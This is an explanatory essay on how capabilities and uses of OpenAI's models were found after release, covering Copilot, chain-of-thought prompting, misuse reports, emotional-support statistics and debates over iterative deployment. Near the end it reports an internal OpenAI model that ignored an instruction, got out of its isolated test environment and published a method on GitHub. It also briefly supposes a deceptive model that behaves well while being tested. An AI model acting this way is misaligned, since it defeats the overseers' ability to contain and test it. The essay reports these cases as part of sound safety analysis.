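GitHub was one of the first outside organisations to test GPT-3 systematically. According to GitHub (2023), its staff had considered working on general-purpose code generation every six months or so, but always decided that the models weren't good enough. When OpenAI gave the company access to GPT-3 in 2020, its engineers collected self-contained programming problems from colleagues and other contributors and tried them on the model. It solved about half at first. The models soon solved over 90%, so the engineers stopped using the test.

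GitHub's figure of one half is far above the zero that OpenAI measured on HumanEval. GitHub's article doesn't describe the problems, how many attempts the model had, or which version produced each figure, and the engineers were recalling the work three years later. Any of these may explain the gap. Still, two competent teams could have disagreed about whether GPT-3 could program.

The engineers who built GitHub Copilot started with a chatbot that answered programming questions. They then tried putting the model into the code editor, where it could suggest the next lines as programmers typed. This worked so well that they dropped the chatbot. OpenAI supplied improved models, first one for Python only, then one for JavaScript and one for several languages. The engineers were surprised by how well the multilingual model did, and it avoided some of the JavaScript model's problems.

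Some later gains came from changing what the software sent to the model. Early versions of Copilot sometimes suggested Python code at the top of a new file in a C# project. The engineers fixed this by stating the language at the start of the prompt. About a month later, they found that giving the file's name and location worked better still. A file called "connectiondatabase.py" is obviously in Python and probably needs code for connecting to a database. They later had the software search the programmer's other open files for passages similar to the one being written and include them in the prompt.

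GitHub judged these changes partly by how often programmers accepted a suggestion and how much of it they kept. Few pre-release testers have such practical measures, because collecting them depends on people doing real work. The measures don't show whether the accepted code was correct. GitHub also describes the gains only in words ("a huge boost"), so outsiders can't compare them with the gains from OpenAI's better models.

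OpenAI already knew that its models could complete code. GitHub's engineers discovered how useful that ability became in an editor that gave the model the right context. OpenAI could hardly have measured this alone, because it didn't run the editor.

### Working step by step

The GPT-3 paper had found the model poor at arithmetic such as multiplication, and the most consequential discovery of that summer was a way around this. In July 2020, some early users of OpenAI's programming interface and some players of the game AI Dungeon set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through a problem one step at a time. GPT-3 could then solve problems that it got wrong when asked for the answer alone. This account comes from *NN Inner Monologue* by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who followed these users closely at the time.

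The role-playing game AI Dungeon gave the public a way around OpenAI's waiting list for GPT-3. Players could get the model to talk about anything, and the version of the game that used it cost around $6 a week. In July 2020, Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020), a post on an economics blog, published a reader's letter about players who were doing "non-game things" with it. One player, "if the author is to be believed", as the letter put it, had GPT-3 write code and poetry, tutor him in pharmacology, and translate between English, French and Chinese.

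Step-by-step working helps GPT-3 because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each token and keeps no record of its earlier results except the text. If it writes down the intermediate results of a long sum, it can build on them instead of doing the whole calculation at once. For this reason, Gwern advised others to express a problem as "a multi-step reasoning process, such as a dialogue", as quoted in *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a user's collection of notes.

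Gwern explains the gain with the same formula that accounts for the jump in scores on five-digit answers. The answer to a problem with several steps is right only if every step is right. Spelling out the steps makes each one easier, so the model gets more of them right. Small models benefit little because they still get too many steps wrong. According to Gwern, the technique appears to work only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters, so someone who tried it on a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-3 would probably have seen nothing interesting.

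Finding an ability could take a user a lot of effort. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes using AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers by *recursion*, that is, by taking the first number off the list, adding it to a total and repeating this with the rest. The user first asked GPT-3 how to approach the problem. It explained one of the steps badly but recovered after a prompt. The user then ran two conversations, one to pick the first number and the other to keep the running total. GPT-3 could do small additions but struggled with large ones. In one full run, the user twice had to ask for a new reply because GPT-3 hadn't given an answer.

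A reader pasted a similar opening question into the game and got a muddled reply. The reader had also tried some of the feats that Marginal Revolution's correspondent described, with much less impressive results. The post's author replied that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that they had nearly given up several times. Another commenter pointed out that the demonstrations people share most will be those in which the human's contribution is hardest to see. Here the user contributed a lot by splitting up the task and carrying results from one conversation to the other.

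This evidence alone could reasonably be explained by the user doing the reasoning and GPT-3 only writing it out. Researchers later verified the ability properly by running step-by-step prompts on fixed sets of problems with known answers. PaLM's gains on maths word problems are much harder to attribute to help from a user.

Research papers on the technique were slow to appear. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, published in February 2021, proposed giving GPT-3 "scratch space" for reasoning. It argued that GPT-3 had already learned many procedures for working through problems, and that the prompt only had to signal that it should use one. It also warned that a model that adds to its own prompt may stray from the task. The paper that made the technique famous as chain-of-thought prompting followed about a year later.

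Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, notes that the chain-of-thought paper came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. He describes this as discovering a year and a half late that a public model was far more capable than people had thought. From this and similar cases, he concludes that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release. Gwern's account supports that conclusion but dates the discovery earlier. Users had found the technique within about two months of the GPT-3 paper, and most of the 19 months passed before it appeared in a widely read paper. A developer who relied on journals and conferences to learn about its own model would have learned of the technique well over a year later than one who read the players' forums.

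It's unclear whether OpenAI already knew about the technique before the release. Gwern says that nobody predicted it and that people found it by trying things afterwards. That's plausible, since OpenAI would have had every reason to report better arithmetic in the GPT-3 paper. But Gwern is partly recounting his own role, because he publicised the discovery at the time, and a company doesn't publish everything its staff notice. The players' part has at least gained wider recognition. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2026 article by Reisner, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*, whose title refers to the message board that some of the players used.

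Developers eventually built the trick into their models. According to Gwern, training models on examples of step-by-step working had become standard by 2023 and produced large gains in ability. Today's reasoning models work this way without being asked. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026, but treats it as unsettled whether "reasoning" is the right word for what such models do.

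### Imitating writers and recognising them

Another of GPT-3's early users, the programmer Mckay Wrigley, wondered whether the model could write like a public figure. He gave it the name of the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman and the topic of creativity, and posted the resulting paragraph on Twitter. Kaufman called it "crazy accurate", but was much less impressed when he chatted with the imitation. The New York Times estimated that perhaps five out of ten such paragraphs would be convincing.

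Some users of later models have reported the reverse ability, in which a model names the author of a text. Two of these reports involve the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to behave as a chat assistant. It reportedly identified the researcher Eric Drexler when he used it to help with his writing. A programmer gave it two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after a couple of rounds it reportedly produced a link that contained her name and led to where she kept her drafts. In 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that an AI needed only 150 words to identify her.

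The two GPT-4 stories are second-hand and don't show how the model identified the writers. It might have recognised a writer's style, or an unusual subject that few people write about. If GPT-4 could reproduce the address of the programmer's drafts, it may have seen that address during training, and perhaps the drafts as well, in which case the text wasn't new to it. Drexler and Piper have both published a great deal under their own names, so they should be among the easiest people for a model to identify. Their experience is therefore weak evidence about the risk to someone who has written a few hundred words online.

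A fair test would use passages that their writers had never put online, and would include writers with a lot of published work and writers with little. The testers would remove names and other obvious clues, count both right and wrong guesses, and check how often the model names the same few famous people whatever the text. Without those counts, nobody can tell whether a model that identifies one journalist can identify writers reliably or made a lucky guess that she remembered and wrote about.

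Developers have a particular reason to measure a model's ability to identify who wrote a text, because users may assume that they are anonymous. Most tests wouldn't reveal this ability, since they give a chat model a task and grade its answer, and few include a question about who wrote the prompt. The stories about GPT-4 came from people who let it continue a text freely. They don't show whether OpenAI already knew about the ability.

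The ability to work out where a photo was taken is similarly hard to measure. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about watching o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, guess a photo's location. His title, as listed in Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, calls the experience "surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining". One correct guess can be startling, but it is weak evidence of how well the model will do on the next photo. A tester would have to remove the location data that phones store in image files, choose pictures that aren't on the web, and report how far off the guesses were across the whole set. The choice of pictures would strongly affect the result, because a famous street is easier to place than an empty field.

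### Who makes the discoveries and how long they take

The cases from 2020 are the only ones here with dates good enough to measure how long discovery took.

| Ability | Who showed it outside OpenAI | When | What OpenAI already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from a description | A web developer | July 2020, about two months after the GPT-3 paper | GPT-3 could write simple Python, but OpenAI learned of the websites from a tweet |
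| Arithmetic by step-by-step dialogue | AI Dungeon players and users of the programming interface | July 2020 | No published sign that it knew |
| App designs from a few examples | A product designer | By November 2020 | GPT-3 could learn a pattern from a few examples, and could write simple code |
| Code suggestions that draw on a programmer's other files | GitHub's engineers | After months of work on Copilot | Its models could complete code |

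Users found abilities within weeks when all they needed was a good prompt. GitHub's engineers took longer because they had to build software, test it with programmers and revise it. OpenAI learned about the web pages quickly because Shameem's tweet spread widely on a site that its staff read. The step-by-step technique appeared in the same month, in a game and on forums, but it needed much more explaining than a picture of a watermelon button. A developer may therefore see a striking screenshot within a day but miss a more important discovery in a long forum thread for a year.

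Most of these people had a practical reason to test GPT-3. Singer wanted to know whether it could do his job, and GitHub had been waiting years for a model that could write code. Many of the players, however, were simply curious, and they had a cheap product that would accept any text. A developer looking for similar discoveries could watch for customers who use a product for something very different from its intended purpose.

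They also had reasons to publicize their discoveries. Shameem founded a company, Debuild, to turn his generator into a product, and his tweet attracted people who wanted to sign up. GitHub had Copilot to sell. Players and forum writers won the admiration of other enthusiasts. Somebody who finds that a model is good at fraud has good reason to keep quiet, so a history based on public posts will underrepresent harmful discoveries. It will also leave out users who tried to get something out of GPT-3, failed and told nobody, so we can't work out from these cases how many attempts an average discovery takes.

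## Uses that developers did not plan for

Fraudsters rarely publish the uses they find for a model, but the company that runs it can learn about some of them from its own records. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews the misuse that the company saw in almost two years of outside access to GPT-3. OpenAI knew that GPT-3 could write fluent text on nearly any subject but had misjudged what some people would want the text for.

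### Misuse of GPT-3

OpenAI had studied the malicious use of AI since 2018, focusing particularly on influence operations, in which a government or other group secretly tries to sway public opinion. When it released GPT-3, it designed its customer rules and misuse detection systems around the risks researchers had foreseen. These included misleading political content from GPT-3 and, later, malicious software from Codex.

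By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation. Some produced spam that promoted dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI admits that it had not anticipated some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be. It doesn't say which was true of the medical spam. A monitoring team would want to know, because it would respond to an unforeseen kind of misuse by searching more widely and to an underestimated one by counting real cases.

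Because its forecast was wrong, OpenAI had no clear policy on some kinds of misuse and took longer to deal with them. The academic tests it used to measure harmful output were also a poor match for what it was finding. Many used multiple-choice questions, or prompts written in a different style from those of real users. Some left out kinds of output that OpenAI had found to accompany misuse, such as erotic content. OpenAI therefore built its own *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories, for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

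It's hard to tell how common any of this was. OpenAI reported "hundreds of actors" but didn't say how many customers it had checked or how the cases divided between medical spam, racist role-play and other misuse. In 2022 it was still exploring ways to share statistics on such incidents. Some kinds of misuse were prevalent enough to surprise the company, but we don't know what share of the total they made up. OpenAI had also built its detection systems with politics and malware in mind, so it may have missed a good deal of other misuse.

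Some unplanned uses were welcome. For example, customers used GPT-3 to summarise large amounts of written feedback, which OpenAI says had not been feasible before.

### A limit aimed at long articles

As an early precaution, OpenAI limited the length of text GPT-3 could generate because it wrongly expected long text to be the main danger. In past influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, and a model that wrote them would save a lot of work.

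The limit on text length makes sense as a precaution only if harmful uses need long text. An advertisement for a fake cure takes a few sentences, and a role-play uses short turns, so neither would come near the limit. The limit also hindered customers who wanted a long report or story for ordinary reasons.

OpenAI later tested longer text with a small number of customers and found that restricting length had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short text could be a greater risk if people used it to spread misleading content or make that content look popular. For example, a propagandist who already has an article may gain more from fifty approving comments on it than from a second article.

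The company published no figures from this trial. Customers who join a trial know the company is watching them and are probably less likely than a propagandist to break the rules. The result is decent evidence that the limit did little good among ordinary customers, but weak evidence that long text is harmless when a propagandist uses it.

### Scams and influence campaigns in 2026

OpenAI now regularly publishes reports on accounts it has banned, and these often describe influence operations. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) summarises the company's report from February 2026. One Russia-linked campaign used ChatGPT to write articles and comments in Spanish about a Russian arrested in Argentina as a suspected cult leader. Its operators put the articles on pages that posed as news outlets and posted the comments through networks of accounts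 to feign public interest. Another campaign placed commentary on African news websites under the name of an academic whose credentials nobody could verify. The propagandists found both long and short texts useful, so OpenAI's original worry about articles had some basis.

The same report describes a romance scam aimed at men in Indonesia. The scammers used OpenAI's models to write advertisements for a fake dating service, then pressed respondents for increasingly large payments. The supervisors spoke Chinese and the workers were Indonesian, so the group relied on the models for translation when the two sides wrote to each other. It also had the models draft progress reports with estimates of how much money each victim would bring in.

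Many honest companies use a chatbot to translate messages between managers and staff. A developer can't remove that ability without making the product much less useful, and has no reason to include it in a test for dangerous abilities. Only the purpose shows whether the use is harmful, and someone has to infer that purpose from the conversations and from what the account holders do elsewhere.

Later reports add more cases of the same general kind:

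- OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group generated comments and images claiming that data centres for AI were raising families' electricity prices.
- OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, began with AI-generated posts on social media. These led investigators to a supposed institute of experts in Israel, whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work and an index that flattered Russia.
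- OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used fake journalists and a think tank.

The reports contain no evidence that these cases are common. OpenAI chooses which cases to describe and doesn't say what share of its accounts they represent. Most of the influence campaigns also seem to have reached few people. The Facebook pages in the Argentine case mostly had a few hundred followers, though some of the articles appeared on regional news sites. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August also appears to have had a relatively small audience. According to Help Net Security, the models only helped write such material, and its reach depended on the accounts and websites that carried it.

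A small audience is less reassuring when the aim is fraud, because a scammer can do serious damage to a single person. Messages in the Indonesian case suggested that the group was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify these claims, and scammers have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses.

The reports also cover only the people OpenAI caught. Someone who ran an open-weight model on their own computer would leave nothing in OpenAI's records. Statistics on ordinary use can't fill the gap either, because the largest published study of ChatGPT conversations excluded banned accounts.

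### Personal advice and emotional support

That study is also the best source on people asking for deeply personal advice, a much more ordinary use that OpenAI had not planned for. After withdrawing an update in the spring of 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users, the company admitted that such advice had not been a primary focus. It was researching emotional reliance on chatbots but had not yet made that research part of its pre-release checks.

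*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025) measured how common this use was. The researchers, from OpenAI, Duke University and Harvard, randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. A program removed names and other identifying details. A language model then assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Nobody on the research team read any of the messages.

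The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Total messages grew from 451 million to about 2.6 billion a day over the same period, so the number unrelated to work rose eightfold. The share rose mainly because existing users changed their habits, rather than because new ones joined. People also sent more messages the longer they had been users, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute partly to better models and partly to "users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities".

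Little of this was openly about feelings. About 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role-play, which included requests for ChatGPT to act as a girlfriend. By comparison, 4.2% were about computer programming.

Still, 1.9% of 2.6 billion messages a day is about 50 million, though this is approximate because it applies the average share for the whole period to June 2025. ChatGPT's total traffic had grown almost sixfold in a year, so the number of such messages would have grown as much even if their share had stayed the same. OpenAI could therefore be right that it was seeing far more personal advice than before, even though its researchers were right to call the share fairly small.

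The true share is probably higher than 1.9%, because the classifier splits personal matters across several topics. Its instructions list "I'm feeling worried" as an example of personal reflection, but put "Give me tips for reducing stress" under health, fitness, beauty and self-care, and an apology to one's boss under personal writing. One person's messages about a bad week at work could fall under all three.

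The researchers also compared the classifier with human reviewers on 149 messages from a public collection. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the classifier's choice of broad topic scored 0.56 against the reviewers' majority view, higher than the 0.47 the reviewers scored against one another. But the classifier labeled messages "self-expression", the broad topic that includes relationships and personal reflection, less often than the reviewers did.

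The sample left out some people who use ChatGPT for personal advice. The study excluded users who gave their age as under 18, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages. It also excluded deleted conversations. People probably delete their most private conversations more often than routine ones, though the study's data can't confirm this.

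Chatterji and colleagues also sorted the messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" messages sought information or advice, "Doing" messages requested a piece of work, and "Expressing" messages did neither. The share of Expressing messages rose from just under 8% in July 2024 to 13.8% in late June 2025. This share does not measure emotional use, because both a confession and a simple "thanks" count as Expressing.

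### Why surveys and conversation records disagree

Other sources suggest that emotional support is one of the main uses of chatbots. A 2025 Harvard Business Review article by Marc Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI, based on examples he collected from Reddit, Quora and online articles. Chatterji and colleagues think this method probably produced an unrepresentative picture. People are probably much more likely to write a long post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that shortened an email.

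Surveys also give much higher figures than conversation records. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 26.7% of respondents said they had used ChatGPT for mental health support, 35.3% for personal finances and 47.0% for advice on health and wellness. The mental health figure is about fourteen times the 1.9% of messages that Chatterji and colleagues counted under relationships and personal reflection.

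Both figures could be accurate, because the survey counts people and the study of conversations counts messages. Suppose 100 people send 100 messages each, and 27 of them send seven messages about their mental health. Then 27% of the people have used the chatbot for this purpose, but those messages are only 189 of the 10,000, or 1.9%. Most people who have ever asked a chatbot for emotional support presumably ask it about many other things too.

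We shouldn't expect the figures to match exactly, because the two studies also differ in ways that this arithmetic doesn't account for. Survey respondents decide what counts as mental health support, and may include tips on stress that were classified as self-care in the other study. They may also forget a conversation or prefer not to mention it. Finally, the survey's respondents are a different group from ChatGPT's users as a whole.

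The figure a developer needs depends on the decision. It should count people to judge how many a harmful reply could reach. Counting messages is better for deciding how much of a general test should cover personal matters, though that decision should also take into account how serious a bad reply would be.

### Signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI used both units to estimate how often conversations showed signs of a serious problem. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which multiplied the shares of users by roughly 800 million weekly users.

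| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | Approximate number of people a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The numbers of people can't be added together because one person may show more than one kind of sign. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

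OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably. Suppose that 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that finds all seven but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 17 people, more than twice the true number. Missed cases would lower the count. OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and says they may change materially.

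Even if measured perfectly, these percentages would describe signs in a conversation, not diagnoses. They don't show that ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's illness. They also don't show whether people in distress are more likely than others to use it, because OpenAI gave no comparable figures for the general population.

These conversations are very rare, but they involve many people. If the estimates are roughly right, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen users would on average include one or two who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI therefore also runs tests made up entirely of difficult cases. It already tested for suicide and self-harm before each release, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models.

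### Personal details in ordinary requests

Emotional conversations are hard to count partly because people rarely separate their feelings from their practical questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) examined this in much more detail in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same main title as the earlier study. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, after a program had removed names and contact details. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

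The study also used the labels Asking, Doing and Expressing, but defined Expressing more narrowly as sharing emotions, statements or reflections. By the end of the period, the classifier gave this label to roughly a fifth of conversations in each country. The share of Expressing conversations rose within individuals' own use. Among 449 people with long histories, it was 13.7 percentage points higher in their last three active months than in their first three, and it rose for 81% of them.

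However, a fifth is too high. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 194 conversations by hand, only 35% of those that the classifier had labelled as Expressing really belonged there (its *precision*). The classifier found 78% of the conversations that did belong (its *recall*). These two rates allow a rough correction:

true share ≈ labelled share × precision / recall = 20% × 0.35 / 0.78 ≈ 9%

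This figure is only a rough guide, because the sample was small and the rates may differ between countries and years. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat a fifth as an upper limit.

The classifier mislabelled some conversations as Expressing. One of the researchers read 100 conversations with that label from each country and found that nearly all contained a request as well as emotion. One person listed their symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine did. Another, in Nigeria, had paid a large sum to an online seller who had stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do. A student in Pakistan asked during exams whether working only near deadlines was a good or a bad habit.

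A labeller might reasonably call these conversations requests for information, but a reply that dealt only with the information could miss that the user was frightened or ashamed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore criticise safety tests that treat emotional support and practical tasks as separate subjects. They add that, with ChatGPT, people were less likely to use their country's dominant written language (English, or Portuguese in Brazil) in Expressing conversations than when they wanted a task done. Topic accounts for most of that difference, but tests in English alone would still miss many of these conversations.

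It isn't clear why people began to disclose more. They may have learned that ChatGPT gives better answers when it has more background. The models also became more conversational over these years, which may have encouraged people to talk about themselves. The histories can't separate these two explanations.

The study also found uses that a fixed list of topics would hide. "Practical guidance", one of the broad topics in OpenAI's list, could cover a question about symptoms or one about religious practice. When the researchers grouped similar conversations without a preset list, translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, with 7.2% of conversations. Health and wellness was the largest in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%), and self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% in Brazil.

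The participants were not typical of their countries, though. The researchers recruited them through Clickworker, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. This probably explains some of the interest in earning money online (5.7% of conversations in India and 5.9% in Pakistan). The findings about how each person's habits changed over time depend less on who took part, but they still describe only people who were willing to sell their chat histories.

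### Uses outside the chat window

A use can also decline in one product's records because people have moved to another product. In the study by Chatterji and colleagues, the share of messages asking for technical help fell from 12% in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. The researchers suggest that programmers may have moved to code editors with built-in models and to *coding agents* such as OpenAI's Codex, which can program with little supervision.

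A coding agent can read files and write and run programs, which makes it useful for much more than software development. Someone could ask one to rename a folder of family photos or add up a year's receipts. A sample of ChatGPT messages can't show how many people do this, and a test set of only programming problems would not cover it. To find out, a developer would have to search the agent's records for jobs whose files have nothing to do with software.

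## Deciding what can be left to learn after release

A developer can't discover every ability and use of a model before release, so it has to decide which discoveries can wait. The usual reason for waiting is that the developer will watch the released model and fix what goes wrong. That reasoning rests on five claims:

1. Tests before release miss some of what a model can do, how it behaves and how people will use it.
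2. Some of what they miss matters.
3. Monitoring would show it in time.
4. The developer could still do something about it.
5. The cost of monitoring is in proportion to the harm it prevents.

All five have to be true of the particular problem. A developer that can rely on monitoring to catch clumsy translations may still be wrong to rely on it to catch help with poisons. Each uncertain step also lowers the chance of success. If monitoring has a 70% chance of revealing a problem in time, and the developer then has a 70% chance of correcting it, the developer will correct fewer than half of the problems that its tests missed (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%).

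### Would better tests be enough?

Developers can't test every possible input to a language model, but they may also call a problem unforeseeable when nobody tried to foresee it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that methods for doing so are immature. A careful list might well have included spam for dubious medicines before GPT-3's customers produced any.

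Better lists would catch more risks, but *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to AI incidents, gives several reasons why some would still be missed. Some appear only when a model interacts with other systems and organisations, which a test environment doesn't contain, and others take a long time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it ended.

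The product can also change after release, so tests that were accurate when the company ran them may no longer apply. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on requests after a long period of safe use. Programs that run the model repeatedly to pursue a goal used to stall a few minutes into each hour, but the higher limit lets them work. Political groups soon use them in a campaign to destabilise a small country.

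Most of the surprises people report seem harmless or useful, like GPT-3's web pages and its summaries of customer feedback, but one serious case can outweigh many of these. A developer also can't label an ability permanently harmless, since even translation helped the romance scammers. The Day mentions Galactica, a Meta model that wrote scientific-sounding text, as Meta had intended. Meta took it offline after users got it to write authoritative-sounding passages, with citations, on the benefits of eating glass.

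These cases show that some surprises matter, but not how often a serious one occurs, so a developer can't use them to decide how much to spend looking for surprises.

### Harm that leaves no trace in conversations

Conversation records show what a model wrote, but not what happened next. If a company stops hiring copywriters because a chatbot does the work, the records won't show the copywriters' loss. In its 2022 review of GPT-3's misuse, OpenAI said it had heard of large productivity gains in copywriting and summarising, which sometimes destroyed jobs and sometimes created them. It said it did not understand the overall effect well, and that its internal studies of social impact had often raised more questions than they answered.

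Even harms that leave a trace can go unnoticed. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer may have more data than it can examine, and that skilled attackers may evade its monitoring. Monitoring sensitive enough to catch nearly everything will also raise many false alarms.

A developer can answer part of this objection by looking beyond conversations to complaints, surveys and the press. In the imagined case of the destabilised country, the company learns of the campaign from investigative journalists, but only after it has happened. Outside evidence helps with problems that develop slowly or do limited damage at first. A developer can't promise to catch a sudden disaster this way, and if it searches more records to compensate, it will face objections about its users' privacy.

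### What a developer can still take back

A company that hosts its own model can block users, switch off features or withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues limit their plan to such models, because a company largely can't enforce these restrictions once other people have the parameters.

Anderljung and colleagues describe how quickly a developer can lose control of a model. In February 2023, Meta announced the language model LLaMA and gave its parameters only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, people had posted the parameters on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. The next month, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA on text from an OpenAI model to imitate ChatGPT, for less than $600. They later took their version offline because of its cost and safety concerns, but left the code for reproducing it online.

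A technique can spread even if the model stays inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found a better way to train a small language model in a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on the company's messaging system. The model followed the contest's instructions instead, got out of its isolated test environment and published the method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries cited it. This method was harmless, but if the model had published a way to disable safeguards, people would also have seen it before OpenAI closed the entry.

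Companies may also hesitate to use the control they have. Customers come to depend on a model, and withdrawing it can cost the developer money, damage its reputation and send business to less careful competitors. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to agree with customers in advance that the developer may restrict a model. With that preparation, the developer of a hosted model could probably still act. If a model's parameters are public, its developer can use monitoring mainly to warn others and to inform decisions about the next release.

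The remaining objection is that monitoring takes staff and computing power that could go into better tests, and that false alarms interrupt people's work. OpenAI says that the first safeguards it built for its long-running model were deliberately conservative, and that it has kept adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. But better tests would not reveal unplanned uses, and a developer can match its monitoring to the risk. Checking a small sample of replies may be enough to learn whether a chatbot is too wordy, while an agent with access to live computer systems may need constant supervision.

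### Releasing in order to learn

People can want a company to monitor a model even if they think the company should never have released it. Under *iterative deployment*, learning is also a reason to release. The developer releases systems in steps, studies how people use them, and improves the safeguards for the next system.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the main argument for leaving some things to learn after release. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so a developer can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all mental work, to arrive in a single leap. In that case, a developer could learn little from today's models about the one that matters, and could only practise by treating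 them with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds that society needs time to adjust, and that people can discuss AI better once they have used it.

GPT-3's release gives this argument some support. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that releasing its models had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. It first offered GPT-3 in a private test and ended the waiting list only when it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

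How much developers can learn from one release about the next depends on how similar the two models are. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes one critic of OpenAI's argument, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who said that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes. He doubted that OpenAI's models would always differ so little. OpenAI says that lessons from earlier models or training methods are useful but not definitive for later ones.

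Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of its 2022 review, praised most of the post but objected to its account of GPT-2. OpenAI had released that model in stages in 2019, holding back the full version at first. The post attributed this caution to the old belief in a single leap. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that the staged release was already iterative deployment. He feared that the post's account put the burden of proof on people with concerns, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company stopped releasing models. Under such a rule, a company could release a model because nobody had yet looked for its dangers.

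Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The people who bear the risk are often members of the public who aren't users. For example, the men in Indonesia who lost money to romance scammers hadn't agreed to any company's terms of service.

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework for dangerous abilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and criticised the company in the Atlantic in October 2026. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that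 one human error can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. In arguing for iterative deployment, OpenAI also cites nuclear power and aviation as models for layered protection. The two sides disagree largely about how much protection must be in place before a system goes into use, and how much a company may add after something has gone wrong.

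Companies have a financial incentive to release a model before dealing with its possible harms, The Day observed in 2023, because the public will find new uses for it. Shameem's page generator and GitHub's Copilot, for example, were both product ideas that people outside OpenAI developed using its models. OpenAI's 2022 review argued that safety and usefulness often go together. The company's InstructGPT models came out of safety research on following users' intentions, and developers overwhelmingly preferred them to plain GPT-3. But the review conceded that more powerful systems often take longer to check, which means giving up immediate profit.

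OpenAI may still be right about what release can teach, despite this incentive. But because the company gains from a release whether or not it learns anything about safety, outsiders should ask what it wanted to find out, how few users would have been enough, and what result would have made it stop. OpenAI's trial of longer GPT-3 texts did fairly well by this standard, because it tested a narrow question with few customers.

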